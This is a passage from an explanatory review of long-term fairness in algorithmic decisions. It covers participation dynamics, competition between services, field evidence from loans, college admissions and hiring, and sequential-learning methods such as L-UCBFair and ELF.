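A decision-maker can also limit the gap in participation directly, without searching for a matching criterion. In *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024) propose that a service maximise its correct predictions while keeping the variance of the groups' participation rates below a set level. For two groups with rates of 80% and 90%, the variance is 0.05² = 0.0025. A test on a fixed dataset can't include such a limit, because participation in the data is the same under every policy.

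In their model, the population has a fixed size, and the share of a group that takes part depends only on the service's current accuracy for that group. People who left return as soon as accuracy recovers. This makes lost participation easier to recover than in the model of Zhang and colleagues, where only newcomers can replace those who leave.

Their illustration shows how badly ordinary retraining can do even so. The service can achieve any accuracies a₁ and a₂ for which a₁² + a₂² = 1, and the share of a group that takes part is

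1 / (1 + e^(−20(a − 0.62))).

Suppose the service starts at accuracies of 75% and 66% and keeps choosing whatever is best for its current users. The last column shows the number of correct predictions per 100 potential users in each group.

| | Accuracy, group 1 | Accuracy, group 2 | Taking part, group 1 | Taking part, group 2 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75% | 66% | 93% | 70% | 116 |
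| After one retraining | 80% | 60% | 97% | 40% | 102 |
| After two | 93% | 38% | 100% | 1% | 93 |
| Equal accuracy | 71% | 71% | 85% | 85% | 120 |

Each retraining reduced the number of correct predictions and drove group 2 away, though it would have increased that number if nobody had reacted. Here the fairest policy is also the most useful one, but this depends on the assumed curves.

Raab and colleagues propose changing the policy in small steps. Each step aims to increase correct predictions, and if participation is too uneven, the step must also narrow the gap. They proved that this eventually leads to a policy that meets the limit on uneven participation and that no small permitted change would improve. The service needs much less information than Zhang and colleagues require. It only needs to know how slight changes to its current policy would affect participation, and it could estimate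 this by trying small variations on some of its users.

In tests based on census records and film ratings, the method always met the limit. Two simpler methods rarely did. One ignored people's reactions, and the other accounted for them only when counting correct predictions. Raab and colleagues assumed the participation curves and chose settings to show a variety of outcomes, so the tests don't indicate how often the simpler methods would fail in practice. They warn that participation may stay very uneven for many rounds before the method succeeds.

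### When people can switch to another service

All of this assumes that someone who leaves has nowhere else to go. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) studies people who move between services, each of which retrains on its own users.

In an earlier example, one group wanted a setting of −1 and the other wanted +1, and a single service drifted towards whichever group was larger. Suppose there are now two services, both set to 0 and each with half of each group. This balance is also unstable. If one service attracts a few more people who want +1, it moves towards +1 and attracts more of them, while the other service moves towards −1. In the end each group has its own service and nobody has any loss, whereas with a single service the same instability drove the minority out.

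Dean and colleagues proved that if people shift towards the services that work better for them, and services retrain to reduce the loss of their current users, the average loss across everyone never rises. In every stable state, each group uses a single service, except in fragile cases where several services are all ideal for the same group.

A small group can still do badly. Suppose 45% of people want a setting of 0, another 45% want 1, and 10% want 5. With two services, the best arrangement has one choose 0.5 and serve the two large groups, while the other chooses 5. But if one service has only the people who want 0, and the other has everyone else, the second service chooses about 1.7. The small group has a loss of nearly 11, but it stays because the other service would be even worse for it. Neither service has a reason to change. The average loss is 1.3, compared with 0.23 in the better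 arrangement.

Adding services generally helps, but it can leave some groups worse off. In a simulation with 50 groups, the average loss fell as services split in two, while the loss of some groups rose. In another simulation, based on commuting times in California, six racial groups sorted themselves among three services. Dean and colleagues note that such segregation may be harmful in itself, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

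*A Market for Accuracy* (2025) models services that compete for market share rather than average accuracy. People choose among the services that predict correctly for them. Where the market settles can depend on the models that services start with and the order in which they update them.

Specialised services also leave people with a poor fallback if the one they use closes. In the two-group example, each service has a loss of 4 on the people it doesn't serve. No single setting could suit both groups in that example, but Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, found that services can become this specialised even when one model could serve everyone well. In their model, people use a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise choose the service that predicts best for them. When τ is at least one half, in some markets at least one service is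 sure to end up arbitrarily bad for the population as a whole, because it learns only from people who already prefer it and never gets the data that would help it attract others.

Narang and colleagues suggest that a service also train on the answers its rivals give to people it doesn't serve. They prove that this limits its loss on the whole population if it copies a service known to be good, or if most of its rivals are good. Experiments on film ratings, census records and product reviews supported the idea, although the choices between services were simulated. If the rivals serve a minority badly, a service that copies them would presumably repeat their errors.

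### When creators leave as well

On a video platform, creators can leave too, which may give viewers less reason to stay. Kiyohara, Yao and Dean (2025), in *Policy Design for Two-sided Platforms with Participation Dynamics*, modelled both sides together. In their model, the number of viewers in a group rises with their satisfaction, the number of creators rises with the size of their audience, and a larger pool of creators produces better videos.

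The usual policy, called greedy, shows viewers whatever they would like most now. Suppose one kind of content is always worth 5 to a viewer, while another is worth 4 today but would be worth 7 if more people made it. A greedy platform never recommends the second kind, so it never gains enough creators to improve. The greedy policy is guaranteed to be best only in special cases, such as when all relationships are linear and every kind of content improves equally as it gains creators.

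Kiyohara and colleagues tested a look-ahead policy that estimates how many viewers and creators each choice would eventually support, then chooses what would work best at those numbers. In a simulation with 20 groups of viewers and 20 of creators, the look-ahead policy did best, while the greedy policy lost creators and ended up with lower total satisfaction than recommending at random. In a second simulation, based on viewing records from 1,411 people and 3,326 videos, the greedy policy beat random recommendation and roughly matched the look-ahead policy. A mixture of the greedy and look-ahead policies did slightly better than either. The records supplied viewers' tastes, but the growth and decline of the groups were again simulated.

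How a platform should protect creators depends on which creators it needs to keep. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform with two groups of 100 viewers and one group of 10. A popular creator has a relevance of 0.9 for both large groups. A niche creator has a relevance of 0.9 for the small group and 0.4 for one of the large ones. A third creator appeals to almost nobody. If the platform shows everyone their favourite, the niche creator reaches 10 of 210 viewers, or about 5%. Creators who reach much less than 10% almost always leave, and the small group is then left with the popular creator, whose relevance to it is only 0.2.

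The platform could guarantee every creator 12% of recommendations. That would keep the niche creator, but it would send 25 viewers to the third creator and reduce total relevance by 16% at first. The platform could instead guarantee recommendations in proportion to each creator's total relevance to viewers. If this guarantee is set high enough to give the niche creator the same 12%, the third creator gets less than one recommendation per round, and total relevance falls by only 4%. The proportional guarantee is better if the third creator's videos are bad. But De Pasquale and colleagues point out that if that creator is the only one presenting an unpopular viewpoint, the platform may need the equal guarantee to keep the viewpoint available.

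## Do real people respond to decisions as the models assume?

Most results on long-term fairness come from simulations. Researchers take old data, such as the 2003 credit scores or a set of census records, and add their own rules for how people will change or leave. According to a survey by Gohar and colleagues, researchers usually propose a model of the dynamics, show that a biased policy becomes unfair in it over time, and suggest a fairer one. The harm they find and the remedy they suggest both depend on the rules they chose.

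Economists and sociologists have studied how real borrowers, students and workers respond to decisions, usually for reasons other than testing these models. Their evidence can still test many of the rules the models assume about how people respond. But people rather than learned models made most of the decisions in these studies, sometimes with the help of a scoring formula. Applying the evidence to learned models therefore assumes that people would respond to software in the same way.

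### Loans approved at random

Karlan and Zinman (2008), in *Expanding Credit Access*, had a South African lender reconsider randomly chosen rejections to measure how a loan affects a borrower. The lender made four-month loans to working people at an annual rate of about 200%. The median loan was $127, or 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

In late 2004, loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants and marked 787 of the rejected applicants as marginal. A computer picked 325 of the 787 at random, and the officers were told to approve them. The officers' pay gave them reasons to avoid risk, and they lent to only 53% of the 325, compared with 2% of the other 462. Six to twelve months later, after the loans had fallen due, a survey firm reached 80% of the marginal applicants' households.

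| Outcome | Effect of being picked for a second look |
|---|---|
| Working at the time of the survey | +11 percentage points |
| Household above the poverty line | +7.4 points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | −5.8 points |
| Has a credit score after one year | +7.6 points |
| Has a credit score after two years | +6.7 points |

Only about half of the people picked for a second look got a loan, so the effects on borrowers would be roughly twice as large. Everyone had a job when they applied, and the loans may have helped people keep theirs by paying for transport or a car repair. But the employment effect may be overstated. In survey answers about job histories, people picked for a second look were only 2.8 points less likely to have left a job, although the margins of error overlap. The mental health of those picked was somewhat worse, mainly because of stress.

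These results support models in which rejection harms applicants, such as Williams and Kolter's, and weaken the simpler assumption that it leaves them where they were. Rejected applicants did not simply borrow elsewhere, and they were more likely to be out of work months later. The lender had also been too strict to maximize its own profit. Borrowers repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans in full, compared with 76.4% of its ordinary first loans, but the marginal loans still appear to have made money.

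The findings on credit scores fit the models less well. Among people who had a score, a second look had no detectable effect on it after one or two years. We can't tell from this whether the usual assumed changes of +75 points for repayment and −150 for default are right. At a repayment rate of 71.5%, they nearly cancel out, leaving an average gain of 11 points per borrower. The interval around the estimate does rule out an average fall of more than about 20 points per borrower.

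The experiment did change whether people had a score. More than a tenth of the applicants lacked one because their credit histories were too thin, and having one raised the chance of approval at this lender by 19%. In nearly all the lending models, everyone has a score from the start, so this benefit of a first loan is left out.

The experiment also casts doubt on using credit scores to measure how well people are doing. Among applicants who had a credit score, those with higher scores tended to do slightly worse on the survey's overall index of income, health and outlook (a correlation of −0.10).

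Karlan and Zinman did not test a fairness rule, and they learned nothing about applicants far below the cut-off, whom demographic parity can force a lender to accept. They also warn that their results may not apply to other markets, and their later work supports this warning. In *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) used credit-scoring software in Manila to randomly assign loans to small-business owners on the margin of approval. The results did not support the usual argument that such loans raise profits, expand businesses and let households spend more. A modeller who assumed that loans had the same effect in both cities would be wrong.

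### Students admitted below the usual cut-off

In the one-step lending model, people with lower scores gain less from being accepted, and those with the lowest scores are harmed. Some critics of affirmative action make a similar argument about colleges, known as the mismatch hypothesis. They say students admitted with lower scores would do better at a less selective college, where their classmates are no better prepared. Researchers could test this after California's Proposition 209 ended racial preferences in admissions at the state's public universities in 1998.

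Before the ban, the University of California (UC) used admissions rules close to the threshold policies in the models. It gave each applicant an index of up to 8,000 points, based on school grades and test scores. In one example from the Berkeley campus, the score that guaranteed a place was 7,150 for most applicants but 6,500 for Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Staff read the applications of people a little below these cut-offs and rejected nearly everyone further down.

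*Affirmative Action, Mismatch, and Economic Mobility After California's Proposition 209* (Bleemer, 2021) tracked all Californians who applied to UC as first-year students between 1994 and 2002, including those who went to college elsewhere. It compared the change in outcomes after the ban for Black and Hispanic applicants (and a small number of Native Americans) with the change for white and Asian applicants who had similar grades, test scores and high schools. If the share earning a degree fell by three percentage points in the first group and rose by one in the second, the estimated effect of the ban would be −4 percentage points.

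| Outcome for Black and Hispanic applicants | Estimated effect of the ban |
|---|---|
| Enrolled at one of UC's three most selective campuses | −7.6 percentage points |
| Degree within six years, all applicants | between −1.7 and +0.3 points |
| Degree within six years, lowest quarter on the index | −4.3 points |
| Degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics | −1.0 point |
| Graduate degree | −1.3 points |
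| Annual wages between ages 24 and 34 | −5% |

Many of these applicants would have gone to the same college with or without the ban, so the effect on those who did change college was probably much larger.

This is good evidence against mismatch, at least over the range of scores that UC accepted. It also weakens the assumption that the benefit of acceptance rises with the score, because the applicants with the lowest scores lost the most when the preferences ended, perhaps partly because the ban caused a larger drop in the quality of the colleges they attended. Bleemer's results don't show that UC could have lowered its cut-offs further without harming anyone.

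The wage estimate is less certain than the estimates for degrees. Black and Hispanic applicants' wages were already falling relative to other applicants' before the ban. After Bleemer adjusted for this trend, a drop of about one percentile remained, or roughly $1,900 a year. The records also leave out self-employed people and those who worked outside California.

The fall in wages was concentrated among Hispanic applicants. Bleemer found no clear fall for Black applicants, although they had moved to less selective colleges at least as much. This supports models that let the same decision affect each group differently, as Zhang and colleagues do by giving each group its own transition probabilities. However, there were far fewer Black applicants, so Bleemer could have missed a moderate effect on their wages.

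Bleemer also studied 6,086 applicants, mostly white and Asian, who had scored close to Berkeley's cut-off for guaranteed admission just before the ban. Nearly everyone above the cut-off got in, compared with about half of those slightly below. People on either side later had similar degrees and wages, though the estimates don't rule out some benefit from admission. Most of the models leave out a rejected person's other options, but these applicants had other good colleges to go to. How much a rejection harms someone depends heavily on their alternatives, which may differ between groups.

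*Affirmative action and university fit*, a 2014 paper by Peter Arcidiacono and colleagues, drew the opposite conclusion from the same ban. It found that minority students' graduation rates at UC rose by 4.35 percentage points after the ban, and attributed 18% of the rise, about 0.8 points, to a better match between students and campuses. Bleemer argues that its data recorded grades and test scores too coarsely to show how the mix of students had changed. With exact grades and scores, the apparent benefit of the ban disappears. Bleemer's evidence is stronger because it uses exact grades and scores and includes applicants who ended up outside UC.

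A comparison across states also points to harm from such bans. *Report Examines Long-Term Outcomes of State-Level Affirmative Action Bans* (Journal of Blacks in Higher Education, 2025) describes an analysis of two decades of census survey data, which compared adults who were over 17 when their state banned affirmative action with younger people whose applications came after the ban. Relative to white people of the same sex, degree completion fell by 1.1 percentage points for Black men, 1.6 for Hispanic men, 0.7 for Black women and 1.7 for Hispanic women. These figures include people who never considered applying to a selective college, so they can't show what happened to any particular applicant.

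### Preparing for a different policy

Admissions policies may also affect how hard students work before they apply. In Coate and Loury's model, a quota could either encourage or discourage such effort. Akhtari and Bau found that racial gaps in SAT scores, school grades, attendance and college applications narrowed after colleges in Texas were allowed to use affirmative action again. Average SAT scores rose for both white and minority students, so a decline among white students does not explain the narrower SAT gap.

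This supports the assumption that people respond to the decisions they expect. Here, a preference seems to have encouraged effort. Coaching might explain the higher test scores, but it is unlikely to explain the better attendance.

The increases in preparation and applications came mostly from students in the top half of earlier test scores. These are presumably the students to whom the policy gave a realistic chance of getting into a selective college. This finding fits poorly with models in which a whole group rises or falls together, such as Williams and Kolter's. A policy could raise a group's average while doing little for its weaker students, who may be the ones the decision-maker most wants to help.

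### When affirmative action ends

Coate and Loury also showed that the benefits of a quota may vanish once it is lifted. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Conrad Miller (2017) tested whether this happens with a US rule for companies that sell to the federal government. Companies with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to make a "good faith" effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce. Companies regularly win and lose contracts, so Miller could use records from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as they came under the rule and as they left it.

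In the first five years under the rule, the Black share of a workplace's employees rose by 0.8 percentage points on average. In the five years after the rule stopped applying, it rose by another 0.8 points.

Earlier researchers had found little or no effect from the 1980s onwards. According to Miller, this was because they compared current contractors with all other companies, including former contractors that the rule was still affecting. Suppose the Black share is 10% at companies that never had a contract, 10.8% at current contractors and 11.6% at former ones. If former contractors make up half of the comparison group, its average is also 10.8%, and the rule seems to have had no effect.

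Miller found that the increase in hiring of Black workers was no larger at companies that later won another contract than at those that did not. It should have been larger if companies had kept hiring more Black workers because they expected to win another contract.

The result weakens the prediction that employers will return to their old hiring practices. It doesn't test the quota model's account of workers, because one employer's contract hardly affects whether training is worthwhile for jobs across a city. Miller argues that the employers changed, partly by getting better at judging applicants. For example, they may have trained recruitment staff, developed job tests or built links with schools. Nearly all the models of repeated decisions hold the quality of the test fixed, so an employer can comply with a fairness rule only by changing its cut-offs. If employers can also improve the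 test, a rule may cost them less and its effects may last longer than the models predict.

Miller can't rule out other explanations. Employers may have corrected a mistaken belief about Black workers, which would be closer to the hopeful case in Coate and Loury's model. Or Black applicants may have preferred workplaces that already had more Black employees. Miller takes the lasting change as a sign that an employer's workforce can settle at more than one racial composition, as in the models with several steady states.

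The rule was also milder than the quotas in the models. Its target depended on the qualified workforce, which makes it closer to equal opportunity than to demographic parity. In 2004, inspectors reviewed only about 1% of the workplaces it covered.

American police forces had stricter requirements. In *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?* (2012), Amalia Miller and Carmit Segal studied law-enforcement agencies that had to take affirmative action because of discrimination lawsuits. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to national trends, and the gains did not erode in the 15 years after the requirements ended. But the Black share of employees stopped growing once the requirements ended, whereas it kept growing at the federal contractors. Neither study measured how well the people hired did their jobs, so neither can show whether employers changed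 their opinion of them.

### Qualified students who never applied

In the models where people leave, they usually do so after a service or lender has treated them badly. The effects of Proposition 209 on applications suggest that people can also stay away before anyone has made a decision about them.

Applications to UC from Black and Hispanic students fell after the ban, and researchers disagree about who stopped applying. In 2005, David Card and Alan Krueger studied where students sent their SAT scores, as a stand-in for where they applied. They concluded that the whole decline came from students with low scores, who were unlikely to get in anyway.

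Bleemer got the same result from SAT score reports but the opposite result from actual applications. About 250 fewer Black students and 900 fewer Hispanic students applied each year after the ban, a fall of 12 to 13%. Almost 80% of these missing applicants would probably have got into at least one UC campus. These estimates assume that the ban didn't change the mix of grades and scores among students eligible to apply. Actual applications are still much better evidence than score reports, because students can send scores to a college without applying.

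Bleemer estimates that UC enrolled about 800 fewer Black and Hispanic students a year in the two years after the ban, and that more than half of them, around 450, were missing because they hadn't applied. A fairness test on UC's applicants would have left out those 450.

This finding supports the variant of the retention model by Zhang and colleagues in which a policy also discourages newcomers. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that people respond to their own chance of a good outcome. Some of those who stayed away had grades and scores that made them practically certain to get into a UC campus even under the new rules. They may have overestimated how much their chances had fallen, or they may not have wanted to go to a university with fewer students like them. We can't tell from the application records which reason applied.

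Applicants can also respond closely to a formula if they know it. Just before the ban, the Davis campus guaranteed admission to most applicants with an index score above a cutoff, which was 6,000 one year and 6,250 the next. White and Asian students just above the cutoff were 13% more likely to apply to Davis than those just below it, so at least some of them seem to have known where it was. This is a small piece of evidence, but the rule was mechanical, much like the threshold policies in the models.

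### Trying again after a rejection

*Beyond rejection* (Pereda, Montoya Diaz and colleagues, 2024) used several years of submissions to Brazil's largest economics conference to study whether people submit again after a rejection. Women were more likely than men to submit nothing the year after a rejection, and younger women and those in weaker departments accounted for the difference. A conference paper matters much less than a job or a loan, though, and someone who skips one conference may submit to another.

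The models of departure generally assume that both groups respond to the same treatment in the same way. If they don't, a rule that treats the groups equally can make their numbers in the applicant pool unequal. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a type of job for the first time each year, and that 60% of rejected men and 40% of rejected women apply again the next year. The employer rejects 90% of each sex, which satisfies demographic parity. The pool settles at 100 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) = 217 men and 100 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 156 women, so women make up 42% of applicants. If the employer rejected only 60% of each sex, women would make up 46%.

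*Reject and resubmit* (Fernandez-Mateo, Rubineau and Kuppuswamy, 2023) applied a more general model of this mechanism to executive recruitment, patents and crowdfunding. The difference in reapplication had a substantial effect on women's representation in some settings and a negligible one in others, depending partly on the rejection rate. The settings make the numbers more realistic, but the long-run effects are still calculated rather than observed.

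The results complicate the rule that Zhang and colleagues derived, which is to equalise acceptance rates when people leave because of rejection. The rule works only if a rejection is equally likely to drive away people from either group. In an interview for London Business School's *Rejection matters*, Fernandez-Mateo warns that a campaign to attract more women can backfire. If the number of jobs stays the same, more applicants mean a higher rejection rate, which eventually reduces women's share. She suggests lowering the rejection rate for everyone, for example by describing the job accurately so that fewer unsuitable people apply.

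### Unfairness that people can't see

London Business School describes an earlier study by Fernandez-Mateo in which many women chose not to reapply after a rejection because they felt that the hiring process had been unfair. They weren't necessarily more averse to risk or more sensitive to rejection than men. In another study the school mentions, women were more likely to reapply if the employer told them that they didn't fit the job than if it cited their quality as candidates or gave no reason.

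A fairness criterion measures something different from these perceptions. An auditor can compare acceptance rates across thousands of people, but an applicant knows only their own result and perhaps those of a few friends. Suppose an employer accepts 10% of applicants from each of two groups, and everyone knows ten past applicants from their own group. About 35% of people will know nobody who got in (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35), and some of them may conclude that the employer doesn't hire people like them. If the employer accepted 20% of one group instead, about 11% of that group would still know nobody who got in. So people can easily misjudge whether an employer is fair.

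Models of departure mostly make a group's retention rate depend directly on its error rate or acceptance rate, without modeling how people perceive those rates. That is plausible for a voice assistant, because people notice when it mishears them. It is less plausible for a loan, because rejected applicants rarely learn whether they would have repaid, and even less plausible when people would have to notice differences between groups. Hashimoto and colleagues avoided this problem in their autocomplete test by asking people about suggestions they had just used.

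People may also stay with a service they know is bad if they have nowhere better to go. Borrowers in the South African experiment accepted loans at 200% a year. Karlan and Zinman report that in an earlier experiment, the same lender's existing customers responded far less to the interest rate than to the length of the loan. For customers like these, retention may hardly fall as treatment gets worse. In the retention models, a flat response makes a group's size more stable, which would look like success to a lender that judged fairness by representation. The lender could overcharge one group or reject too many of that group's good applicants for years while the group's share of customers stayed the same.

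## How can a policy be learned that stays fair over time?

Small loans helped borrowers in South Africa but had disappointing results in Manila, so a lender can't rely on the field evidence to predict how its own applicants will respond. It has to find out from its own records or by trying policies on real people. Methods differ in how much they use each.

### Decisions as a Markov decision process

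Most researchers describe the task as a Markov decision process, a standard model of someone who acts again and again on a changing system. It has four main parts:

- The state is what the decision-maker sees now, such as one applicant's credit score or the distribution of scores in the whole population.
- The action is what it does, such as accepting an applicant or choosing a pair of cut-offs.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
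- The reward is what the decision-maker gains in that round, such as a bank's profit.

The decision-maker looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action in round t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that searches for such policies by trial and feedback.

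"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If the state is only a credit score, two people at 600 have the same prospects in the model, even if one person's score has been rising for years and the other has just defaulted. A lender can fix this by including more of a person's history in the state, but it then needs more data.

In this model, fairness can be a limit on the gap between groups in every round or a condition on the long-run result. Gohar and colleagues describe one long-run condition, return parity, which requires the groups' expected total rewards to differ by no more than a set amount. A later gap in one group's favour can then offset an earlier gap in the other's.

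### When fairness now delays fairness later

Suppose an employer can train 80 people a year from two groups of 100. Training qualifies half of the unqualified people who receive it, and nobody loses a qualification. At the start, 20 people in group A and 60 in group B are qualified.

| Number qualified | Equal places every year | All places to A in year 1, equal places in year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A 20, B 60 | A 20, B 60 |
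| After year 1 | A 40, B 80 | A 60, B 60 |
| After year 2 | A 60, B 90 | A 80, B 80 |

Giving each group 40 places satisfies demographic parity every year, but A is still 30 points behind after two years. Giving A every place in the first year closes the gap that year. It also produces more qualified people by the end (160 rather than 150), because the equal split gives 20 second-year places to people in B who are already qualified. The drawback is that the 40 unqualified people in B have to wait a year.

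Segal, George and Dimitrakakis (2023), in *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias*, found a similar pattern when the decision-maker knows how the system changes. Fairness seemed to reduce utility over a short horizon, but the two aligned over a long one.

The employer may still have no right to do this. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue for fairness in each round, partly because a temporarily unfair decision may break discrimination law even if the long-run result is fair. An employer that trained nobody from B for a year would clearly risk a lawsuit.

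### Choosing where the population will settle

Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, avoid learning on live applicants because the effects of decisions take so long to appear. Common datasets report reoffending after two years, students usually graduate three to six years after admission, and loans can run for 30 years. A lender that waited to see the effects of its policy before revising it could rarely revise it. Frequent revisions would also be a problem, because people with identical features would get different decisions in different years.

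Their method has three steps:

1. From past records that follow people over time, estimate each group's chance of repaying at each score, and the chance of each next score after each decision and outcome.
2. State the goal as a property of the steady state, such as the same distribution of scores in both groups.
3. Search for one fixed policy whose steady state meets the goal.

For group s, let ℓ(y | x, s) be the chance of outcome y at score x, π(d | x, s) the chance that the policy makes decision d, and g(k | x, d, y, s) the chance that the next score is k. The chance of moving from x to k is then

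P(k | x, s) = Σ g(k | x, d, y, s) π(d | x, s) ℓ(y | x, s),

summing over decisions and outcomes. The lender controls only π.

A standard theorem guarantees that the population reaches the same steady state from any starting point if people can get from any score to any other in some number of rounds and the scores do not repeat in a fixed cycle.

For example, suppose scores are either low or high. In each round, 20% of high scorers drop to low, whatever the lender does. A low scorer who gets a loan moves up with a chance of 0.6 in group B but only 0.3 in group A, and one who is refused stays low. The lender wants 60% of each group to be high scorers. If it lends to half of the low scorers in B and all of them in A, 30% of low scorers move up each round in both groups. The share of high scorers, h, then follows

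h′ = 0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) = 0.3 + 0.5h.

If A starts at 10%, it goes to 35%, 48% and 54%. If B starts at 90%, it goes to 75%, 68% and 64%. Both approach 60%. A target of 75% would be impossible to meet, because 60% of A's low scorers would have to move up each round, and even lending to all of them would move up only 30%.

The groups are far apart in the early rounds, and subsidies can help there. A one-off grant that lifted A from 10% to 60% would bring it to its final level immediately without changing that level. A subsidy that permanently raised A's chance of moving up would change the final level too. Rateike and colleagues show that subsidies of this sort can make the early rounds fair as well, so the lender doesn't have to give up short-term fairness to get long-term fairness.

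They tested the method on simulated populations that started from real data. It learned more stably than policies that ignore the future and reached a better balance of utility and fairness. But the simulated people followed fixed transition rules, as the theorem requires. The method also lets a bank learn from another lender's records if scores respond the same way at both, which the bank should check first.

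### Learning while people respond

Yin, Raab and colleagues, in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (2023), start from the opposite position, that nobody knows how people will respond until a policy is in use. In their model, the state is the whole population and the action is a classifier, such as a pair of cut-offs. Each round has a reward and a fairness score, which is 1 minus a measure of disparity such as the squared gap in acceptance rates. Two totals measure how much the decision-maker loses by having to learn:

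Regret = total reward of the best policy that meets the fairness requirement − total reward obtained,

Distortion = max{0, required total fairness − total fairness obtained}.

Their algorithm, L-UCBFair, divides time into episodes of a fixed number of rounds. It works as follows:

1. Before each episode, estimate from all past data how much future reward and future fairness each region of possible cut-offs would bring.
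2. Add a bonus to regions with little data, so that the decision-maker explores them.
3. Add the two estimates together, multiplying fairness by a weight ν, and choose cut-offs at random, with better regions more likely.
4. After the episode, raise ν if the estimated fairness fell short of the requirement, and lower it if there was fairness to spare.

With high probability, total regret and total distortion grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. For example, if total regret is 10 after 100 episodes, growth at that rate would bring it to 100 after 10,000, and the average per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. The guarantee covers only totals, so any single episode may be very unfair.

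It also assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in some set of features of the population and the policy. Yin and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to find suitable features, so even this method needs some earlier data. They also tried a more flexible deep-learning method, R-TD3, which has no guarantee. It gives fairness almost no weight at first and increases the weight steadily until the end of the episode.

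In simulations based on census records, with episodes of 150 rounds, policies chosen only for their immediate results drove the groups' qualification rates apart. The two learning methods brought both groups to high qualification rates and had lower losses. In a separate artificial population, generous acceptance reduced people's incentive to become qualified, whereas in Texas affirmative action seems to have encouraged effort. In the artificial population, L-UCBFair accepted fewer qualified people early on than it could have, and qualification rose. An advantage of learning a policy during use is that the decision-maker doesn't have to guess which way people will respond.

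The time this takes is a serious obstacle. If a round lasts a year, one episode lasts 150 years. An online service that updates its model every day might learn this way, but a mortgage lender couldn't. Yin and colleagues add that nobody can truly validate the approach without deploying it on real people, which may be unethical.

Stricter fairness rules during learning slow it further. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* by Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) requires that the learner never favour one action over another with a higher long-term reward, even before it knows the rewards. Any learner that obeys this rule needs time exponential in the number of states to get reasonably close to the best policy. If each extra state, such as a score level, doubled the time, 20 more would multiply it by about a million. An approximate version of the rule avoids this exponential growth.

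*Algorithms for Fairness in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) presents a method that aims to keep group fairness throughout learning, with high probability, by starting from a policy that is safe under cautious assumptions. Its regret can grow as N^(2/3) over N episodes, which is faster than the square root of N. For 1,000 episodes, these values are 100 and about 32. Regret is measured only against policies that meet a stricter fairness limit than the method's own.

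### Refusing to return an untested policy

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) replaces the long-run forecast with a statistical test. Its algorithm, ELF, uses records of people's features and groups, the old model's predictions, and a later measure of how people fared, such as their savings rate after two years. ELF can be used without knowing how decisions affect that measure.

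1. Split the records in two.
2. Use one part to train a candidate model that is accurate and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Use the other part to estimate the candidate's delayed effect on each protected group, by off-policy evaluation, which reweights the old records.
4. Return the candidate only if the estimate clears the target by a sufficient margin. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose the old policy left group A with an average savings rate of 5%, and the bank wants a new policy to do at least as well. The weighted records for a candidate model average 5.6%, with a standard deviation of 4 points. With records from 400 people, the bank can be 90% confident that the true average is above 5.6 − 1.28 × 4/√400 = 5.3%, so the model passes. With only 25 people, the lower limit is 5.6 − 1.32 × 4/√25 = 4.5%, so the model fails and the bank gets no new model.

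The chance that ELF returns a model that misses the target is at most δ, which the user sets in advance (10% in this example). If an acceptable model exists, ELF will almost certainly return one once it has enough data. These guarantees assume that the world hasn't changed since the bank collected the records, which is a strong assumption when effects take years to appear. They also require that the old model had some chance of making every prediction the new one would make. The target can be modest, as in the bank's test, which a policy that helps A slightly and B enormously would pass.

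Weber and colleagues tested ELF on records of young people in US foster care, with a model that predicted whether they would later have a full-time job. They required that, for both Black and white youth, the average delayed effect be at least as good as under the old model. Across 500 trials, ELF never returned a model that failed this requirement. Ordinary logistic regression and three methods that enforce static fairness criteria always failed it for at least one group.

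ELF's accuracy was 83% with 1,000 records, compared with over 90% for the other methods, though the difference shrank as the data grew. ELF returned no model with fewer than 1,000 records, and returned one 91% of the time with 4,096.

The comparison is less impressive than the failure rates suggest, because the other methods had no information about the delayed effect. The effect was also invented. In the main experiment, a positive prediction added 0.9 to anyone's later well-being, and the rest of that well-being was mostly random noise. When predictions had less influence, ELF returned a model less often and its accuracy fell as low as 84%.

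### People whose outcomes nobody sees

ELF's records include whether each person succeeded. A lender learns this only about the people it accepts, so it can find out which loans were mistakes but not which refusals were.

Suppose the bank from the earlier worked example, which breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment, thinks that a set of applicants from group A would repay 75% of the time. The true figure is 85%. The bank refuses them all, so it never sees the repayments that would correct its estimate. If it had believed 85% when the true figure was 75%, it would have lent to them and learned of its error from the defaults.

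Lending to some of these applicants at random can correct the bank's belief. If 1,000 of them apply each year and the bank accepts 200, it learns their repayment rate to within about five percentage points. If the rate is 85%, the bank earns 50 on those loans and can earn 250 a year afterwards by accepting all 1,000. If the rate is 75%, it loses 50 once and learns that it was right to refuse them.

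In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019), Kilbertus, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues studied how to improve a poor policy in this situation and concluded that the decisions must be partly random. In their experiments, "learning to decide" (searching directly for the policy with the best results) also worked better than "learning to predict" (fitting a repayment model and then applying a cut-off). *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) adds that more careful predictions, such as those that allow for missing data or uncertainty, may avoid the problem.

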